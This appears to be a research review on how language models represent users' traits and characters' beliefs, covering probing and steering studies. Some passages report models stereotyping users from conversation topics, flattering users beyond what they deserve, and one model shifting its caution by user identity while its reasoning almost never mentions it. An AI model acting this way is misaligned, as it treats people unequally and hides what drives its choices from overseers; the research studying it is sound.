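In conversations with stereotypically Asian content, Gemma 2 9B's probe labeled the user Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The comparison with neutral conversations matters more than the raw percentages because the probes were sometimes unreliable. For example, the age probes for both models drifted toward "child" over the course of neutral chats, for no obvious reason.

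Asking the models directly rarely revealed these assumptions. When asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Probes were more accurate when users stated a trait, but they still made errors. Llama's probes still recovered more than 90% of stated traits after six neutral rounds, while OLMo 2's accuracy for age fell to 67%. When the user's interests fitted a different gender from the one they had stated, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes had a stronger effect on Gemma, whose probe chose the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for white users whose interests fitted another group's stereotype.

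Steering could correct this, but only when the user had stated an identity. Pushing the activations toward the user's stated group made that group the model's most likely answer in more than 77% of conversations. For users who had said nothing about themselves, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered toward "no information", and answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. They had learned that direction from bland introductions, so it may represent how such introductions sound, and adding it may not remove an assumption the model has already made.

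### Does the model track the person or the topic?

Even a well-controlled stereotype experiment may not distinguish an inference about the user from an association between topics. If someone mentions a Kwanzaa celebration and then asks for movies, a model might suggest films about Black families because it infers that the user is Black, or because the subjects are related.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched dialogues in which the assistant's turns covered the same topics and only the user's cues differed. Every dialogue ended with a request for five movies. For each pair, they measured how much the cues changed the model's activations and how much they changed its recommendations. Across five models, the two changes were strongly correlated in the conditions where the recommendations changed most, with the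 correlation reaching 0.87 for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama-3-8B.

A correlation like this isn't surprising, since the activations determine the output and the researchers chose layers where patching had already shown an effect. Yan and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing a cue's average direction from the activations while the model was writing. This often suppressed the cue's influence better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. For some models and traits, but not others, they could remove one trait's influence and leave another's intact. The direction clearly affects the recommendations, but it could represent either that the user is Black or that Black culture has come up.

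Evidence from real conversations suggests that models infer users' traits largely from the topic. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections totaling about 34,500 English conversations by people who had reported their own demographics. They first asked a strong model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the traits of users in one collection. It did better than always guessing the most common category for only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models performed better than chance, but still poorly. When the researchers balanced the data between two categories, the best scores were around 70 out of 100.

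They then added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Average recommendations for different demographic groups never differed by more than $571, while those for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. Topic was generally the best predictor of the recommendation. People who had been discussing luxury travel got higher figures, and people who had been discussing job searches or budgets got lower ones. For Gemma 3 12B, recommendations to two users discussing different topics differed by $1,678 on average if the users belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't.

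The topic of a conversation can still act as a proxy for demographics and lead to unequal treatment. Younger people in the study talked more about job searches, so they got slightly lower salary recommendations. This could happen even if the model had no information about anyone's age.

The two kinds of data bias scores in opposite directions, which could explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier ones. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, the wording gives the traits away, so even a weak method can score well. In real conversations, people often write nothing that reveals their age or religion, so even a good method may score poorly, and a poor score doesn't show that a model would miss clearer evidence. The 2026 study cites work by Staab and colleagues in which language models approached human accuracy at inferring personal traits from social media posts. The models in the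 2026 study also saw only one conversation at a time, while a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has much more evidence.

### Beliefs about what the user wants

A detailed user model may be more likely to cover what the person wants than their demographics, because what they want usually matters more for predicting or writing a good reply. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in requests for personal advice, including posts by people who had behaved badly and asked a Reddit forum whether they had. Sycophancy here means affirming users more than they deserve.

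When the researchers asked models to describe what the person might be thinking, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. They also had the models rate each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wanted emotional support or was in the right. They trained probes to predict these ratings from activations, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Sycophancy changed as they expected for eight of the nine assumptions. For the other, that the user wanted objectivity, it changed in the opposite direction.

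*Social Priors* (2026) repeated part of Cheng and colleagues' work with five versions of a model. In four versions, stated assumptions about the user correlated with how validating the replies were, at 0.15 to 0.35. The fifth showed no correlation. Cheng and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.62, so the link seems real but weaker and less general than their results suggest.

The models' assumptions were also often wrong about real people. In a user study by Cheng and colleagues, people wanted objective information more often from an AI than from another person when asking the same question. The models didn't adjust for this, so their assumptions fit someone confiding in a friend better than an actual chatbot user.

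All of these experiments need some way of deciding what the model believes, as opposed to what is true of the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used the model's own answers as the standard. They had it read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits that included income, mood, intent and trust in AI. Then they ran two copies of the model. The first read the conversation. The second got only a question about the user, along with a short summary of the first copy's activations:

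$$v = Ah_1, \qquad \tilde{h}_2 = h_2 + Bv$$

Here $h_1$ is the first copy's activation vector at the end of the conversation, and $h_2$ is the second copy's. $A$ compresses $h_1$ into a vector $v$ of 128 numbers, and $B$ adds $v$ to the second copy. Holmov and colleagues trained only $A$ and $B$, so that the second copy would give the same answers as a model that had read the whole conversation. If the second copy does this, $v$ must contain enough information to reproduce those beliefs.

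The method made the beliefs easier to change. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering $v$ from one value of a trait toward another changed the model's answer about that trait 78% of the time. Steering the ordinary activations by the same amount changed it 21% of the time, and steering in random directions changed it 13% of the time. Changing the inferred intent also affected how often the model refused harmful requests. But steering one trait altered answers about the other twelve 37% of the time, so the traits aren't cleanly separate.

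Holmov and colleagues also trained probes the older way, on messages that state a trait or strongly hint at it. These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the target was the model's own beliefs. Results from artificial cues may therefore be weak evidence of what a model infers in an ordinary chat.

This method doesn't fully separate person from topic either. If the 128 numbers encoded only that the conversation was about maternity clothes, the second copy could still infer that the user was probably a woman once it was given the question. The belief would then be one the model can infer when asked, rather than one it had already represented during the conversation.

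### A type or an individual?

These vectors, found by Holmov and colleagues, look more like variations on a standard user than separate individuals. The vectors for different users were so similar that only about 20% of each was specific to the user. The researchers' probes classified the average vector as a middle-income European man who was apolitical, calm and well-intentioned, but with confidence only about the good intentions. Transformer activations tend to have a large common component whatever the subject, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that there is a default person. But in experiments by Yan and colleagues, cues that a user was white had no significant effect on any model's recommendations. This would be expected if the models' default user were white, although the cues may also have been weak.

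The traits also seem to add together in the model's activations. When Yan and colleagues put cues for two traits, such as race and gender, into one dialogue, the activations changed by roughly the sum of the changes that each trait's cues produced alone. The recommendations changed by 28 to 38% less than the corresponding sum. A person's traits interact in ways that a sum can't capture, so the model's representation looks more like a list of labels than a model of how someone thinks.

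Such a list could still be fairly specific. The categories for Holmov and colleagues' 13 traits allow about 2.8 million combinations, or a little over 21 bits. The real number is lower because some of the traits overlap. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. On these four traits, the models seem to place users on a single scale from difficult to agreeable.

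The best evidence that a model can treat a user as an individual comes from tests with famous people's identities. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude the names, e-mail addresses and jobs of 280 users and compared its behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely than average to be suspicious of a borderline request when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when the user was Emily Bender, another well-known figure in AI. Across several tasks, invented people with the same employers as the famous ones shifted Claude's behavior in the same direction but by less, so the employer doesn't explain the whole effect. Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of the trials checked.

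These are differences in behavior, and nobody has yet traced them to activations. They also depend on what the model learned about public figures in training, which it can apply as soon as it sees the name. Few users are public figures. For everyone else, the evidence so far suggests that the model represents a few coarse traits and a guess about what the person wants, much of it stereotyped and hard to separate from the topic. This representation isn't very stable either, since three people who used Chen and colleagues' dashboard noticed that it kept changing and lost information they had given at the start.

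Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may well represent more about the user. The probes would also miss any trait that researchers hadn't listed, such as a user's sense of humor or a grudge against a colleague. More open-ended tools might detect such traits, such as the decoders in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

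## Can a language model keep a character's belief apart from the facts?

The writer of a story decides what each character knows, so researchers can label every belief exactly, whereas they can't be certain what a real chat user believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used such stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* to look for beliefs inside two chat models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B.

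The stories came from BigToM, a collection that GPT-4 wrote from templates. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues ended each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four cases:

| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
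|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

The third column shows the view of an all-knowing reader, and the fourth shows Noor's. Zhu and colleagues saved the output of every attention head at the last token of the statement and trained a separate linear probe on each head. For the reader's view, the probe on the best head in Mistral was right 97.8% of the time, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. For the character's view, the probes on most heads did no better than guessing, and the best reached 78.3%. Other probes were trained to classify stories into the four cases, and the best of these scored 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

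Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models represent other people's beliefs as well as their own. The claim about the models' own beliefs goes beyond the data, because the label for the reader's view records only whether the statement fits the end of the story. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about probes trained on true and false statements, which may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true.

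### Two facts that add up to a belief

In these stories, every label depends only on whether the character saw the event and whether the statement is true at the end. A probe could score well by detecting one or both of these facts, even if the network did not represent anyone's beliefs.

Predicting the reader's view requires only the second fact, and the wording of the statement may reveal it. The events in BigToM are often mishaps, such as a monkey eating the ripe mangoes, a cat crushing the tomatoes, or a cold night wilting the flowers. Zhu and colleagues print examples of stories where steering changed the model's answer, and in eight of the first nine, the statement that is true at the end describes something going wrong. A classifier without access to the story could often label "the flowers are wilted" as true and "the flowers are fresh" as false.

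The four-way probes need both facts, but they can score well even if the network never combines them. Suppose one direction in the activations records whether Noor saw the swap and another records whether the statement is true. The four cases are then the corners of a square, and a linear probe can pick out each corner. So a high score is no evidence that the network represents Noor's belief.

The character's belief is a harder test. Noor believes the statement if she saw the swap and the statement is true, or if she missed the swap and the statement is false. These two cases are at opposite corners of the square formed by the four possible cases, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe that had only the two separate facts could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. A score well above 75% would therefore show that the network itself had combined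 the facts.

Zhu and colleagues tested the ten best attention heads in Mistral against a 75% baseline, and all ten barely beat it, scoring between 76.5 and 78.3%. This margin is weak evidence, because the heads were the best of 1,024 and the 100 splits all reused the same stories. The pattern of errors is a little more encouraging. A probe that got three of the four cases right would score 100% on one version of the stories and 50% on the other, while the best head scored 81% when the character saw the event and 76% when they missed it. Probes with a hidden layer did better, but such a probe can combine the two facts by itself.

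Even a much higher score wouldn't show that the network tracked Noor's belief during the story, because the network might infer that belief only when it reaches the statement.

### Steering toward the character's view

Zhu and colleagues then steered the 16 most accurate heads while the models answered questions such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. They tried several directions: toward "the character believes this", away from "this is true", and, using a joint direction from the four-way probe, toward "the character believes this and it is false". The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character saw the event and when they missed it, and the percentage of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

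| Model and direction | Saw it | Missed it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, character believes this | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from true | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, joint | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, character believes this | 73 | 50 | 42 |
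| DeepSeek, away from true | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, joint | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The joint direction doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs, while random directions had almost no effect. The joint direction also left Mistral's scores on general tests of knowledge and language nearly unchanged, so the improvement doesn't come from a broad change to the model.

In DeepSeek, the same treatment raised the score by 27 points when the character missed the event but lowered it by 10 when the character saw it. DeepSeek got both versions right in 38% of stories, up from 37%, and random steering did slightly better. The joint direction seems to have pushed DeepSeek toward the outdated answer whether or not the character held the outdated belief.

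Mistral got both versions right far more often with steering, so its improvement needs a different explanation. Steering adds the same vector in both versions, so the vector can't indicate whether Noor saw the swap. Mistral must already have had information that separates the two versions, but its bias toward the true state of affairs outweighed that information. Steering may have helped simply by reducing this bias. That would also explain why steering away from "this is true" had a clear effect on Mistral while steering toward "the character believes this" had none. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that the reader's view overpowers the character's. But under this explanation, the evidence that the model uses a direction is weakest for the one most directly linked to Noor's belief.

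The joint direction also transferred to other tasks. In one, the model had to predict what the character would do next. In another, it had to infer the character's belief from their action, without being told whether they had seen the event. Steering raised Mistral's score for getting both versions right from 26 to 33% on the first task and from 16 to 22% on the second. DeepSeek's score rose from 31 to 37% on the first but fell from 29 to 28% on the second. On ToMi, a set of stories in a quite different style, Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63.8 to 71.0%. The direction is therefore not tied to one template, but a direction that pushed the model toward outdated answers in general would transfer too.

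### Bigger models and changed prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the residual stream instead of single heads.

Accuracy for the reader's view was 95% even with the smallest model, Pythia-70M. A model that small can barely follow a story, so the label seems to be predictable from the wording alone. Model size mattered much more for the character's view. Pythia-12B reached about 60% and Llama-2-13B about 80%, although Llama-2 was also trained on nearly seven times as much text. Further training for chat raised the best score by 20 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, 11 points in the 13-billion and 5 points in the 70-billion, which reached about 90%.

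That last score is the best evidence from these probes. It is well above the 75% a probe could reach by using the two facts separately, so the largest model does seem to combine what the character saw with what the statement says. A simple word count can't explain the score either, because it also only adds up separate clues. But a text classifier might, if it looked for "does not see", checked whether the statement describes a mishap, and combined the two. Bortoletto and colleagues report no text-only baseline, so we don't know how well such a classifier would score.

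The controls they report don't address this. In one, they shuffled the labels at random, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. This was guaranteed, because no probe can predict random labels for stories it hasn't seen. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoided this because each word kept its random label in the test data. In the other control, they compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 dimensions before training the probes. The probes usually kept most of their accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the original, so they don't depend on having thousands of weights. But the remaining dimensions could still encode the two facts or the wording.

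Two other controls would help: a network with random weights, as in the chess experiments, and a probe for an arbitrary combination, such as whether "the statement is true" and "the character is a woman" are both true or both false. Large networks may make many such combinations easy to read by accident. If this one were as easy to read as Noor's belief, a score of 90% would mean much less.

There may also be a problem with how the data were split. In the early layers, probes for the character's view did worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues blame overfitting, and note that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and raised all such scores to 50%. We would expect scores below chance if different versions of one story ended up in both the training and test data. A probe that had memorized that Noor believes the milk is almond milk would then give the wrong answer for the version where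 she misses the swap. Putting all versions of a story in the same split would prevent this.

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompts in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added a second statement, taken from another story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They had the story spell out what the character believed at the start.

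Spelling out the initial belief made the character's view easier to decode. The other three changes generally made it harder, including the one about the end of the story, which should have helped. Decoding accuracy for the reader's view stayed at about 95%, even with the irrelevant statement. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models have robust representations of the facts but fragile ones of other people's beliefs.

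A less interesting explanation is that judging a character's belief combines two pieces of information, and an error in either can make the judgment wrong. Suppose a network correctly records whether the statement is true 98% of the time and whether Noor saw the swap 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, combining the two gives the right answer about her belief 88% of the time. If a few random tokens reduce accuracy on what she saw to 75%, accuracy on her belief falls to 74%, while accuracy on the reader's view stays at 98%. Probing separately for whether the character saw the event would show whether this happened. The irrelevant statement may also not be neutral, because it leaves two statements to judge instead of one.

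Their steering results were stronger than those of Zhu and colleagues. Their steering vector was the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers. With it, Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right in 91% of stories, up from 47% without steering and compared with 59% for the earlier method. As with Mistral, the model must already have had the information that separates the two versions. But a vector made from right and wrong answers may just favor right answers. Steering also improved every model on control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor works, which suggests the effect isn't specific to taking someone else's perspective.

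### Models that watch video

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models that take video as well as text. In their dataset, GridToM, a yellow triangle and a white triangle move around a map with three rooms. The yellow triangle watches the white one enter the red room, then goes into the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open. The white triangle then moves to the purple room, and the model must say where the yellow triangle thinks the white one is.

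Tests need both versions because a test made up only of false beliefs would have given two ordinary models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, perfect scores. Given the video and a text description, GPT-4o answered 100% of the questions correctly when the door was closed but only 6.2% when it was open. It almost always gave the outdated answer, as if every story were the Sally-Anne story. Llama-3.3-70B, using text alone, scored 100% with the door closed and 0% with it open.

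Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two 7-billion-parameter video models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, and found many heads that separated positive from negative examples well. For the false-belief stories, however, the positive examples used video from the yellow triangle's viewpoint, which hid everything behind the closed door, while the negative examples used video of the whole map. A probe could separate these by detecting which video the model had received. A fair comparison would use the same video and change only the statement about the belief, as they did for the stories with the door open.

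Steering improved the scores, but not to much above chance. LLaVA got both versions right 0.8% of the time before steering and 22.0% after, while two coin flips would get both right 25% of the time. So the steering may only have stopped the model from giving the same answer to both versions. Qwen2-VL's scores rose to 60.4% with the door open and 97.4% with it closed. If those figures came from the same run, it would have got both right at least 57.8% of the time, but the paper gives 31.2%, so the scores may come from different steering settings. Li and colleagues made a useful comparison by steering toward the all-knowing view, which helped less, but they report no test with random directions.

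### Beliefs that don't come from seeing

The Noor stories can't show whether a network represents her belief or only combines what she saw with what is true, because both would give the same answer in every story. A story in which Noor misses the swap but a customer tells her about it could distinguish them, because she would know the truth without having seen the event.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* comes close to this test on somewhat newer models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. In some of its stories, a character's belief depends on what she sees. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. In others, the text states that Anna believes the cup is blue. The model has to name a color, so it can't succeed by judging whether a statement is true, and both colors appear in the painting stories. The order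 of events also varies. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went last. The 7-billion-parameter models didn't have this problem, and in 99% of cases, swapping which painter Carol saw changed the belief Qwen2.5-7B attributed to her.

The researchers then found the directions in the activations that controlled the answer in each kind of story. In the base models, directions learned from one kind kept 74 to 97% of their effect when applied to the other. A record of who saw what can't explain this transfer, because nobody sees anything in the stories that state a belief. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, however, directions learned from stated beliefs kept only 47% of their effect when applied to beliefs the model had to infer.

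These directions also controlled the model's answers about the cup's real color, so they don't represent a belief as such either. They seem to encode "blue" without marking whether blue is the fact or what Anna thinks. A probe at the color word still distinguished the two with perfect accuracy in every layer from the first to the 28th, though the perfect score in the first layer probably reflects nearby words such as "believes". The model selects between belief and fact elsewhere, when it processes the question. Sahin and colleagues found that some of the attention heads involved in false-belief tasks also respond to outdated photographs.

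## How does a language model look up what a character believes, and is the mechanism specific to minds?

If one stored "blue" can serve as either a fact or Anna's belief, the model has to find the right value when it is asked a question. Prakash and colleagues give the most detailed account of how it does this. They traced the process through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using a set of very simple stories they called CausalToM.

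In one of these stories, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The correct answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is "coffee". The answer to the same question about Bob is "unknown", because under the rules in the prompt, characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw themselves. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% of these questions right. Many smaller models did much worse, and Llama-2-7B got only 1%.

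### From "Carla" to "coffee"

A language model processes the word "coffee" before it reaches any question about it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model therefore stores information in a form it can retrieve later, using a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies the same label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the information at the earlier word. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later position where the information will be used. An attention head then compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the information beside the matching address.

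Attention heads are well suited to this. A head turns the residual stream at the later position into a query vector $q$, and the residual stream at each earlier position $s$ into a key vector $k_s$. The weight it gives to position $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. A pointer produces a query that lines up with the key from the matching address. If the fraction in the formula is 5 for the matching address and 1 for the only other one, the matching position gets 98% of the weight.

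The labels in these stories are ordering IDs, which mark whether something is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID.
2. It copies the IDs of the character and container to the position of the drink. The word "coffee" now carries the address "second character, second container", as well as its own ID, "second drink".
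3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it brings their IDs to the end of the prompt as a pointer, finds the matching address and retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. It uses "second drink" as a new pointer, finds the word with that ID and retrieves "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

The swap described earlier, which changed "coffee" to "tea" or "beer", tests the last step. In the second story, Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle, so the answer, "tea", is the first drink mentioned. In all 80 pairs of stories, copying the second story's activations at the end of the prompt into the original run gave "tea" after layer 56. Between layers 34 and 52, it gave "beer", which isn't the right answer to either story.

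The pointer must also refer to the drink's place in the order, not its owner. If it had referred to "the drink in Carla's cup", the answer would have stayed "coffee".

A similar experiment tests the address. The researchers reversed the two sentences of the story without changing any names, containers or drinks. They then copied the activations at each drink from the reversed story into the original run at the same drink. The word was still "beer", but its activations now carried the labels of the second character and second container. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer "beer" when asked about Carla.

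They also swapped the labels at their source, on the names and containers. The answer usually stayed the same, as the hypothesis predicts, because the address and the pointer both change and so still match. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the model gave the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34. These results are good evidence for the hypothesis because it correctly predicts when the swap will fail to change the answer, and general damage to the network wouldn't produce this pattern.

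### When Bob can see Carla

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, but she can't observe his. Bob now knows what is in the cup, so the answer about him changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookup, the visibility lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label and copies that label to later words. When the label and its copy match, the model retrieves information about Carla, whom Bob can observe.

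To test this, they copied activations from stories in which the character could see into stories in which the character couldn't. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing them at the question worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, only replacing both sets of activations worked.

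They take the gap as evidence that an address and a pointer have to match. A simpler explanation may be that several heads move the information over several layers, so replacing the activations at either end partway through would leave the model with a mixture of old and new information. The researchers also couldn't establish what the lookup retrieves. Their initial evidence suggests that it is Carla's ordering ID, but in a story with two characters, "the person Bob was watching" and "the other person" are the same person.

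### Where the account is weaker

The same lookups appear in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. All three models could also handle three characters with three containers and three drinks when no character could watch another, but none was reliable when the characters could watch each other.

Models may also use more than ordering IDs to find things in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how lookups by position fail as a text links more groups of items, and proposes that models also use two other kinds of lookup. One finds an item through the name of something linked to it, such as Carla, and the other uses a pointer to the item's own word. The "beer" result shows that the model relied on position in stories with two drinks, but it may not do so in a novel.

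Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same procedure in the stories about Noor's milk. When they took the pointer from a story whose answer was "thrilling plot" and put it into Noor's story, the answer changed from "almond milk" to "oat milk". The pointer can't have carried the words "oat milk", because the story it came from had no milk in it. But the activation directions that held the pointer were quite different from those in CausalToM. The model seems to use the same procedure with different internal codes, so a detector trained on one kind of story might miss the procedure in another.

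A bigger problem for deciding whether the mechanism is specific to minds is that no character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Each container gets one drink, and each character either knows what it is or has no belief about it. The lookups that find what Carla believes is in the cup would work equally well for "What did Carla put in the cup?" Noor's story does involve a false belief, but Prakash and colleagues call their evidence from such stories preliminary. Learning what happens when a belief differs from the facts requires a different experiment.

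### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues compared false beliefs with other records that go out of date. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In the matched version, she sees him move it. The photograph stories replace Alice with a photographer who takes a picture before or after the truck moves, and the question is where the picture shows the truck.

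The third task uses a short Python program instead of people and places. The program creates a list called `a`, defines `b` with either `b = a.copy()` or `b = a`, and then changes an item in `a`. The model has to state what `b` contains. `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps the old values, while `b = a` only gives the same list another name, so `b` shows the change. The copied list is like Alice's belief when she misses the move, and the renamed list is like her belief when she sees it.

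In some pairs of prompts, the researchers exchanged the two locations, which changed whether the belief was out of date but kept the correct answer the same. In others, they changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date. They then patched each head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found two groups. The divergence heads, which signal that a record no longer matches the world, were mostly in layers 29 to 35. The retrieval heads, which find the answer, were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Only five heads belonged to both groups for beliefs. When the researchers changed both the answer and whether the belief was out of date, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads.

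The divergence heads were much the same in all three tasks. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.87 for beliefs and Python code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. Surprisingly, the pattern for beliefs was closer to the pattern for code than to the pattern for photographs, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in the pattern for beliefs. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, but some heads may matter more for beliefs.

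The same heads could still be doing different things in different tasks, so Sahin and colleagues also steered them. They chose 22 divergence heads that mattered for beliefs and, for each task separately, found the direction in each head that separates outdated from current records. Directions from photographs shifted belief answers by 23.2 logits and directions from code by 15.6, compared with 20.9 for directions from the belief stories. Even the smallest shift, 15.6 logits, multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about six million.

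Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions.

| Source of directions | Belief answers | Photograph answers | Code answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The heads seem to carry a shared signal along with others that depend on the task, since a single signal for "out of date" would put all these numbers near 100%. The transfer may work best on belief stories partly because the researchers selected the heads for their role in those stories.

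The heads might also have simply been tracking position in the text. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first, so a head that responds to the first location would look like a divergence head. The code prompts help separate these explanations. In those prompts, the divergence heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with the difference between copying and renaming (0.85) than with the position of the item in question (at most 0.21). When the researchers matched the position of the answer word between prompts, patching these heads still had about 90 to 100% of its usual effect.

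The researchers also tested whether the divergence signal directs the retrieval heads' attention. On false-belief stories, 26 retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the new one. When the researchers removed the signal just before these heads, the new location got more attention than the old one. When they added the signal to stories in which the character knew about the move, attention shifted toward the old location.

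But the answer usually stayed the same. Adding the signal produced the outdated answer in 31% of true-belief stories, and removing it produced the current location in only 5% of false-belief stories. So the signal affects where the model looks, but the model must also use other information to choose its answer.

Sahin and colleagues connect their results to the lookback account by suggesting that the divergence signal selects the old or the current value, and that the retrieval heads then find the right word by matching pointers to addresses. They also list several limits. Their stories came from three simple templates, each with one change to the world. They tested only first-order beliefs, which are about the world, and not beliefs about what someone else believes. They studied two models and steered only Qwen. Finding a general mechanism also doesn't rule out additional circuits that deal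 only with beliefs. Researchers could look for such circuits by searching for heads that affect answers about beliefs but not about photographs.

### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

The experiments with Anna's cup also support a general mechanism. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* looked for the part of the activations that makes a model answer with the color Anna believes the cup is instead of its real color. The models normally completed the bare phrase "The cup is" with the real color. The researchers took a small part of the activations from a different prompt, about someone's belief about another object in another color, and inserted it at the end of this phrase. The models then always gave the color Anna believed the cup was, and never the color from the other prompt. The inserted part therefore switched the answer to Anna's belief without carrying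 a color itself.

The models also use this switch in ordinary runs, where nothing is inserted. Removing it from such runs of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. A separate switch selects the real color.

The belief switch seems to work for more than beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on sentences in which an object has one color in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past, a hypothetical situation or somebody's belief. They trained a switch on one kind of sentence and tried it on the others. On average, it changed the answer 79 to 92% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for random switches, and belief did not stand out from the other kinds.

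This comparison may make beliefs look less distinctive than they are. The texts stated every belief outright, in sentences such as "Alice believes the flower is green", which have nearly the same form as "In the painting, the flower is green". A model can treat both openings as labels for where the color applies. Inferring Alice's beliefs from what she has seen might require more than this labeling.

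### The photograph test in people

Neuroscientists use stories about outdated photographs for a similar reason, because they want a task as much like a false-belief task as possible but without a mind in it. In *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample*, 462 adults without autism read both kinds of story. The belief stories produced more activity than the photograph stories in several areas, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the left and right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

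Many researchers think that people have dedicated machinery for reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues cite work in which activity in the right TPJ reflected what situation a person had in mind, regardless of whether that person was correct. The divergence heads in Qwen, by contrast, signal whether a record is out of date, regardless of what it contains or whether it belongs to a person.

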